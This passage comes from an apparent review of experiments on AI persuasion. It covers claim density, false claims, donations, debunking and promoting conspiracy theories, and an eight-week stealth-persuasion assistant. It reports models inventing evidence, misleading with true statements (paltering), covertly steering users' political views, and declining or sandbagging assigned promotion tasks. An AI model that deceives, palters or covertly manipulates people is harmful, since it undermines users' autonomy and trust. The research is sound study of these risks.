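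Facts again seemed to explain most of the pattern. Among the commercial models, claim density accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Newer models may supply more facts without any new instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues with a newer model, and counted about 2.9 times as many claims per message. The newer model is the obvious explanation, although the studies differed in other ways.

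Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that using the best option for every factor would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, described the AI in this and a related study as effective at persuasion, "although not extraordinarily" so. That seems a fair description of how often people give in, but it fits less well as a comparison with general-election advertisements and canvassers, whose effects are often hard to distinguish from zero.

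### True and false claims

We might expect a persuader that wins by supplying facts to struggle when the facts are against it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their conversations, mostly with a language model that could search the web, and compared a sample of the model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The draft-selection method also made the open models slightly less accurate. In the combination that persuaded best, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, so a typical listener heard six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

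The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. For a given number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, although this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones that support its case.

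The falsehoods also did not seem to make the AI much less persuasive, which should worry anyone relying on epistemic vigilance. People in the debater experiments were also unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. At 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, a new one arrives every 23 seconds, while the listener is also reading and writing replies. Looking up even a few would take longer than the conversation. Comparing claims with existing beliefs does little to expose an invented statistic when the listener knows no figures on the subject.

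In the quiz, by contrast, people resisted many of the wrong answers, but they were choosing between two options and would have got 70% right by themselves. Vigilance works when people have something to check a claim against. The hospital pharmacist would therefore be better off with a short proposal containing a few claims she can verify than with a long, well-informed conversation. Truth still limits how far a persuader can sway someone who has good records and time to consult them, but it makes little difference with a stranger who has neither.

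### From opinions to actions

All this concerns what people say they think. In the petition studies, effects on opinion and on signing were almost unrelated, which suggests that what people do may need a different explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran these studies with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a person had to go to a separate website after the conversation, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

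AI persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second, which compared eight strategies. One strategy was to supply information about the issue, as in the earlier work on opinions. Others were to ask people to plan exactly when and how they would act, lead them from small commitments to larger ones, or have them imagine regretting doing nothing. A final strategy let the model mix any of these.

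Providing information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for planning and 23.7 for the mixture. In the first study, conversations changed opinions more when people felt they had learned more from them (a correlation of 0.87), but those conversations did not produce more signatures (−0.15).

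The eight strategies did not differ much in their effect on signing, though, and even the least effective had a large effect. Much of this effect may come from something they all share, such as several minutes of friendly attention followed by a request. Most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, so persuading an opponent to sign would be a harder test.

The last of the debater experiments compared how well AI and expert canvassers could persuade people to act, in this case by donating to charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues first reported that the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and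 the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. Their November 2026 revision puts the AI's effect at more than three times the canvassers'. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven things that might lead someone to give, six of which its instructions didn't mention.

The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI also got donors to give more. These are impressive results for a ten-minute chat, but it is easy to give away a £1 windfall or sign a petition. Nobody has shown that AI has the same advantage when agreeing could lose someone their job or put a patient at risk.

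### How many opponents gave in, and for how long

Averages are a poor guide to how certain persuasion is, so two other results from the debater experiments matter more here. The first is that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. Some of them would probably have switched anyway, since people near the middle of a scale do not always give the same answer twice. The other half still did not support the policy, even though the debaters had picked stances they thought were easy to argue for, nobody argued the other side, and participants were asked for their views immediately afterwards.

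That is far from a foregone conclusion for any one person, but it could be enough when only one person's signature is needed. If all five of the hospital's pharmacists oppose a proposal and the system has an independent 48% chance of persuading each, the chance that at least one agrees is about 96%.

Second, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this with a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the experiment with canvassers. The effects of human persuaders had also faded substantially. People who had taken part in the donation experiment received a new £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

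The team had not planned this follow-up when it registered the experiments, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who do not. But the pattern fits the 2025 experiments, in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within months, whoever does the persuading. The experiments did not test whether further conversations with the same persuader could maintain or strengthen the effect.

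### How far the curve goes

Extending these trends suggests that AI will become more persuasive only slowly. If ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points, then raising the typical effect of the best 2025 models from 10.6 points to 30 would take more than a trillion times as much, so no developer will reach 30 points just by adding computing power.

Extrapolating from claim density gives a similar result. Comparing the elite debaters, who made about three claims, with the unrestricted AI, which made about 37, implies a gain of roughly 1.5 points for each doubling of claims. Comparing the slowed AI with the unrestricted AI implies a gain of about 2.6. At those rates, the AI would need between 1,500 and 19,000 claims in one conversation to double its effect of 13.9 points. At its present rate of about 50 words per claim, 1,500 claims would take about 75,000 words, the length of a novel.

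These are rough estimates from a handful of averages, and they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The 2025 experiments, in which the AI rarely made more than 25 claims, fitted a straight line of 0.3 points per claim reasonably well. If that line continued, another 50 claims would add 15 points, but the returns already seem to be flattening. The line predicts a gap of about 10 points between the debaters and the unrestricted AI, and the real gap was under 6. Reading time also limits how many claims a conversation can hold. Six replies of nearly 300 words take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed, which is half of the conversation. A person could read a novel's worth of claims over several months of daily chats, but no experiment has tested whether the same curve applies when the claims arrive that slowly.

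The curve has held across a wide range, which is some reason to trust it. The same relation appears among the humans and among the AI systems, so someone who had studied only human persuaders could have roughly predicted how well a machine with ten times as many facts would do. That is a good reason to expect modest gains from adding still more facts.

The curve is much weaker evidence about other methods of persuasion, because every point on it comes from a persuader arguing with a stranger about public policy for a few minutes. It contains no information about a persuader who spends a year earning someone's trust, works through their friends, or changes what they care about. Even in short conversations, its results for opinions don't carry over to actions, since the strategy that supplies the most facts was the worst of eight at getting signatures.

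In the petition studies, researchers tried 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts as well as the eight planned strategies, and the draft-selection system could favour any kind of reply that worked. None of this turned up a technique that came close to working on everyone, which makes it less likely that present models could find an easy one. It is weaker evidence about later models, because such a search can only find approaches that the model writing the messages can come up with and carry out.

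If a new method did appear, we should see a persuader far above the curve, with a large effect from few claims. The closest example so far is the coached human debaters, who needed only four or five claims to persuade as much as the slowed AI did with twelve.

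## What dialogues about conspiracy beliefs show

Few people's outlook depends much on a policy like the two-child cap, so experiments on political opinions may make persuasion look easier than it usually is. Conspiracy theories seemed a harder test. A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) cites estimates that as many as half of Americans believe one.

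Psychologists had several reasons to expect that facts would not change believers' minds. Believing in a plot may give someone a sense of control, or of knowing what others do not, which gives them a motive to dismiss evidence against it. Believers can also fit that evidence into the theory, for example by taking an investigation that finds nothing as a sign of how far the cover-up goes. Earlier interventions, mostly tested on people who were not committed believers, had an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations.

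Costello and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation for this poor record. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A general leaflet leaves most of those reasons unanswered. Few human debunkers know enough to answer whatever a believer brings up, but a language model might.

### The 2024 experiments

They ran two experiments with American adults, which worked like this:

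1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, in their own words, and then the evidence that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the analysis left out anyone who answered below 50.
3. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. It answered the reasons they had given, they replied, and this went on for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
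4. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
5. Everyone rated the same sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. From its starting level, belief fell by about 20% in the treatment groups and by 1% and 3% in the control groups.

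In the first experiment, most believers who argued with the AI stayed at 50 or above on the scale, but 27.4% ended below 50, on the "false" side, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The effect was smaller, but still 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Although each treatment conversation was about a single theory, the effect also spread a little to other theories. Among a set of well-known theories, participants' belief in those they had accepted beforehand fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group.

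Costello and colleagues questioned the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and the participants' belief in the theory they had discussed had not detectably recovered. In the political experiments, by contrast, more than half of GPT-4o's effect had gone within a month. One possible explanation is that people can remember why a piece of evidence is wrong and seldom hear a new case for the theory afterwards, whereas they hear political arguments from both sides every week. The experiments did not test this explanation.

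### The correction

These figures come from the original version of the paper, which relied on faulty data. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error added spurious rows to the public dataset.

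In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported. Belief still falls by about 20% on average, and the drop still lasts two months. Some detailed figures may shift slightly.

Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

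### Facts, rapport and trust in the machine

A long chat with a patient, fluent AI involves much besides facts. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 to try altered versions of the conversation on 1,290 conspiracy believers. The table gives the main results.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Same as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
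| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the fact-free version differed reliably from the original. It still told people that their theory was false, and it used many more stories and metaphors than the original. Exchanging stories had worked for deep canvassers, but here stories without evidence achieved little. The experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about 6 points, so rapport may still help.

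A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a dialogue reduces belief more than a single message does. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single message therefore produced most of the effect. Among people who started above 50, 23.1% ended below it after a dialogue, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

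*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people defer to a machine because it seems neutral. Its 955 participants held either a conspiracy belief or some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. GPT-4o argued against the belief in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". When asked afterwards, 45% of those told "expert" clearly described the expert as a human and 21% suspected an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how much the beliefs weakened. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and the other beliefs by 5.

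Research on health conspiracies suggests that chatbots may even be less persuasive when people see them as AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI.

Trust in the source still matters somewhat. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 2 more points for each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, although it fell by more than 10 points even among people with fairly low trust. A warning can also reduce the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had heard that the model was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. People seem to judge an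 AI mainly by what it tells them until someone gives them a reason to distrust it.

### Other theories, and the average across trials

The method also works on theories tied to party loyalty. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. An AI that answered their specific claims reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked no better than tailoring it to the information they relied on.

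Facts are a less obvious explanation for why dialogues reduce belief in theories that are only a few days old, because few facts are known by then. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations held soon after the attempts on Donald Trump's life in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. After the July 2024 attempt, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, yet the conversations still reduced belief. Even with little specific evidence, an AI can point out how little anyone knows and offer ordinary explanations, which may be enough to weaken belief in a theory that people have only just adopted.

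Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a pooled estimate from nine trials that AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who had an AI dialogue would end up less convinced than about 67% of the control group.

That is much larger than the 0.16 of earlier interventions but well below the 1.15 and 0.79 reported in the two experiments of 2024. The 2024 figures may exaggerate the contrast because those experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. This narrowed the spread of initial ratings, and dividing the same fall in points by a smaller spread gives a larger effect size.

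### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In all these studies the AI argued for a conclusion that was nearly always true, so we can't tell from them whether people follow good evidence or whatever a well-informed machine tells them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, in which AI systems argued both for and against conspiracy theories.

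Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part, so they were less convinced than the believers studied in 2024. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The instructions let the AI invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

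For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all the safeguards from GPT-4o, and for the second they used the ordinary version. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, and in the fourth they compared four of the most advanced models of the time. The table leaves out one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because it mostly did not follow the instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change when debunking it | Gap |
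|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 25 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39 |

The last column shows how much the average belief depended on the AI's instructions. Because the AI's target was chosen at random, the column measures steering, as the quiz with right and wrong answers did. If people in the fourth experiment started near 55, as they did in the first, then after about ten minutes Claude would have left the average person at about 78 or about 38, on opposite sides of the midpoint, depending on which position it had to argue.

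The newer models moved people much further than GPT-4o did, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation. In the debater experiments, length and speed together accounted for the AI's whole lead over coached humans, so extra text rather than better arguments could explain some of the gain here too.

The gap also varied widely between participants. It averaged an estimated 39 points in the quarter who were easiest to move and 17.5 points in the quarter who were hardest. People who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to move. Political views made no clear difference.

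### Whether truth has an advantage

When the AI was free to lie, debunking a conspiracy theory did not consistently shift average belief more than promoting it did. In the first experiment, people who talked with the promoting AI rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer than people who talked with the debunking AI did, and their trust in AI rose more.

In that experiment, however, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Part of this difference is probably because more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The average starting rating was 55, and a person had to start at 40 or above to fall by 40 points, or at 60 or below to rise by 40. If initial ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 90% of people could have fallen that far and about two-thirds could have risen that far. Accounting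 for this would shrink the difference but not remove it, since about 18% of those with room to fall that far would have done so, compared with about 10% of those with room to rise.

Debunking did better than promotion when people imagined speaking in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with any model, a change that could be due to chance.

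Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care before repeating something that might be false, because being wrong in public damages their reputation. Here again, a persuader changed people's opinions without a matching change in their behaviour, although in this case the behaviour was only imagined.

The instruction to be accurate made the clearest difference, cutting the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds while hardly affecting debunking. Promotion weakened partly because GPT-4o did not really try in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of its usual effect.

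That remaining effect shows that an accuracy rule can't stop an AI from misleading people with true statements, which is known as paltering. Under the rule, only 6% of the checked claims made in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 23% without it, but belief in the theories still rose. Checking claims one at a time won't catch much of this, because an AI can mention a real secret programme, leave out why it has nothing to do with the theory, and let the listener draw the conclusion.

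Outright lies may not be the main source of persuasive power. When promoting a conspiracy theory, Gemini made clearly false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41%, yet Claude raised belief more.

GPT-5.2 went further than the accuracy rule without being instructed to. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

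So most of truth's advantage in these experiments depended on the speaker. Listeners could not check dozens of claims during a chat, and they moved about as far towards a false conclusion as towards a true one. Their protection came from models that refused to argue for the false conclusion, and a model's developer decides whether it will refuse. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards gave almost no protection, since the model tried to promote the conspiracy theory 97% of the time. An operator who wants to mislead people can choose a model that refuses less often.

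The 2024 study offers weak evidence that truth matters more than this. About 1% of participants named a plot that really happened, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, and the AI did not reduce their belief. But that is only about two dozen people, and the AI may have recognised the plots as real and declined to argue against them, so the result may not reflect the participants' own judgement.

### Corrections as a remedy

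Everyone whom an AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and talked with a new copy of GPT-4o assigned to identify and rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below that starting level.

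One participant was unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The participant's rating rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and few people's ratings changed this much. But it shows that a person can become nearly certain of a claim in a few minutes and lose that certainty just as quickly.

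The corrections had advantages that would be rare outside an experiment. They came immediately, before anyone had acted on the new belief or repeated it to friends. The correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to persuade. Participants also learned that somebody had set out to mislead them, and lies are easy to detect when people know the motive behind them.

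It is also unclear whether people ended up believing the truth because it was better supported or because they heard it last. In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran the same correction after debunking conversations, and the effects of debunking persisted. But a model told to rebut false claims would have found few in those conversations. A fairer test would follow each debunking with an equally skilled attempt to restore belief in the theory.

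A hospital could still use the idea by having a second AI, from another supplier, read everything the ordering system has written to the pharmacist and reply to it before she decides on the drug-ordering proposal. Checking for false statements would not be enough, because the ordering system could mislead her with true ones (paltering). The second AI would also need access to the hospital's records so that it could tell her what the ordering system left out.

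### Moving a belief and choosing where it goes

People who worry about superhuman persuasion can take the 2024 study as evidence that AI could change any belief. Psychologists had described conspiracy believers as almost immune to argument, yet a model that is now several generations old weakened their beliefs in under ten minutes. The effect lasted for months and appeared even among people who had built their outlook on the theory. If a system this simple could do that, strong conviction protects people less than it seemed to.

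The same results also fit the view that people weigh what they are told. Belief moved when the AI gave relevant evidence and barely moved when it did not. It also moved less far than the persuader wanted, which is what Mercier says good arguments usually achieve. In *Just the Facts*, the average participant in the standard dialogue of the first experiment went from 80.5 to 69.6, and so still thought the theory more likely true than false. (The results are less kind to another part of Mercier's account, which treats many strange beliefs as ways to impress or please others. A belief held only for show should not respond so well to facts.)

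*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined conversations on a public website where anyone could argue with the 2024 study's AI. Afterwards, 61% of visitors were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed their rating, and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was a rating of 100 both before and after the conversation. Many visitors were probably joking or trying to beat the AI, and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about sincere believers. They may be better evidence of what happens when people treat the AI as an opponent.

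The 2024 study is weak evidence of steering, even if every believer could be moved. The AI argued in only one direction, which the evidence favoured. In the first experiment, the conversation moved about 25 more believers in every hundred across the midpoint than an unrelated chat did. A persuader that could reliably produce that change would have moved nearly all of them.

The 2026 study is much better evidence, because the AI had to argue for either side and succeeded on average with both. But the participants were unsure, like the nearly undecided judge, so they were probably the easiest people to steer. Nobody argued the other side until the correction, and participants gave their ratings immediately. The false beliefs might have faded within weeks or lasted as long as the true ones did in 2024, but the researchers could not ethically leave them in place to find out.

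These studies did not test whether an AI can talk someone who firmly and correctly rejects a claim into accepting it. Costello and colleagues list sowing doubt among sceptics as a next step. The untested case matters most for the pharmacist if she has seen the ordering system make bad mistakes. If she has no settled view of the proposal, she is more like the 2026 participants, and ten minutes with a persuasive system might decide which way she leans.

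## Whether AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with an AI that would try to persuade them. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people to listen. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person receives a message and then accepts it or does not. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI had concentrated on acceptance and mostly ignored the cost of getting anyone to engage.

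A weak persuader with a large audience can change more minds than a strong one with a small audience. A chatbot that persuades 20% of the people it talks with, but talks with only 1% of voters, persuades 0.2% of the electorate. An advertisement that persuades 0.5% of its viewers and reaches 60% of voters persuades 0.3%.

### Experiments during election campaigns

The strongest evidence that AI can change how people mean to vote comes from experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes how they ran the same test before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. People rated the candidates, explained their preference, and then exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen side. They knew that it would try to persuade them, according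 to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

Two months before the American election, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking with AI chatbots, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump (more than two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine). In Canada and Poland, supporters of the other side moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one participant in ten in those two countries and one in 25 in the United States reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Roughly a third of the effect persisted a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

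Lin and colleagues also had about 500 people in Massachusetts discuss a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that opinions shifted more on this measure than in any of the three national elections. The small effect in the US presidential race probably had more to do with the subject than with the voters, since the Massachusetts participants were Americans too. Most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics.

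The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison is loose because the studies involved different people in different years.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues tested AI conversations and prerecorded messages on the same pool of people. In their first experiment, some Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Each method raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

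Later models were more persuasive than ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four models from 2025 raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points and the ad's was 5.9, but the ad's figure is an estimate from the earlier experiments because a technical fault had replaced the ad with a blank page. The newer chatbots also wrote about twice as many words per conversation as the older ones, which may explain part of their gain.

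Telling the models to rely on information made no overall difference, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. This does not fit the view that models persuade mostly through facts. The same instruction had made models more persuasive in the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so its effect evidently depends on the model.

None of this includes the cost of finding an audience. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that cost by buying ads through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to invite people to talk with a chatbot.

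| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in the experiment would survive in real life, where people are not told to pay attention. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The table uses 1% for the ad and 100% for the chatbot. At 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, even its cheapest version would cost about $340 per persuaded voter.

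Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad inviting them to talk to the chatbot for a dollar wrote it at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. A model twice as persuasive would double the extra votes, still fewer than one for every thousand people who saw the ad.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

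A company that runs a popular assistant could change the assistant's instructions so that it tries to persuade the people who already use it every day. Velez and colleagues tested this in 2026 by building their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instructions to persuade people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. People used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and those who already used another AI could bring over their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second, the stealth group, had an assistant instructed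 to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The third group also kept the ordinary assistant, but after the eight weeks each person had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose this policy because opinions on it should have been easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into everyday talk about jobs, money and the effects of AI.

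| Effect in the direction argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 | 21 |

The yes-or-no item measured whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. The stealth effect on this item could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The interval for the open conversation runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points.

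Many people in the stealth group never received the message. The researchers had expected almost all of them to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without those changes. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

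The figure of 0.034 therefore averages over many people whom the assistant never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on those it did try to persuade, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in exposure, since the instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, assuming that the instruction affected people's views only through those arguments. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the gap.

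The stealth messages were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Their effect also had more time to fade, because the researchers measured the open chat's effect as soon as the chat ended. The estimated effect of exposure was 0.14 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had one in the last seven days. These figures suggest fading, but only tentatively, because the study did not randomize who had a recent opening.

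In the British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14. One open conversation might then have about four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion on a decision a month away, rather than ten times.

More exposure did not lead to more persuasion. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks through the stealth instruction to estimate how often there would have been an opening for persuasion. The third of people with the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect. But two brief mentions in two months is very little exposure, so the result provides almost no evidence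 about an assistant that argues with someone every day.

A more worrying result came from a side experiment during the third week of normal use. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A whole conversation on the subject with a slanted assistant had five times the effect of eight weeks of passing mentions.

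Even though the assistant was discreet, the stealth group rated it 0.13 points higher than the ordinary group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias, on five-point scales. They trusted and used it about as much, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues think a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But the differences they measured were small, and customers can leave only if they have something comparable to switch to.

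Velez and colleagues list reasons their study might overstate or understate persuasion in ordinary use. They paid people to use the assistant, added features to create openings for persuasion, and chose an issue on which views should move easily, so ordinary use might produce even less persuasion. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the models had no special training in persuasion. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks, and they knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive information. Training alone would probably not raise the effect much. Post-training raised persuasion by at most about half in the British experiments, and the same increase here would take the effect from 0.034 to 0.05. A bolder instruction could raise it far more but would also be easier to detect. Outside auditors could look for it by sending an assistant the same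 questions over time.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli looks for AI persuasion outside experiments and finds none that works. His most prominent case is the American midterm elections of November 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them, and warned that this was an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October its count was 220 ads and $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Tadepalli cites a late-October release from the project that puts the total at $187 million.

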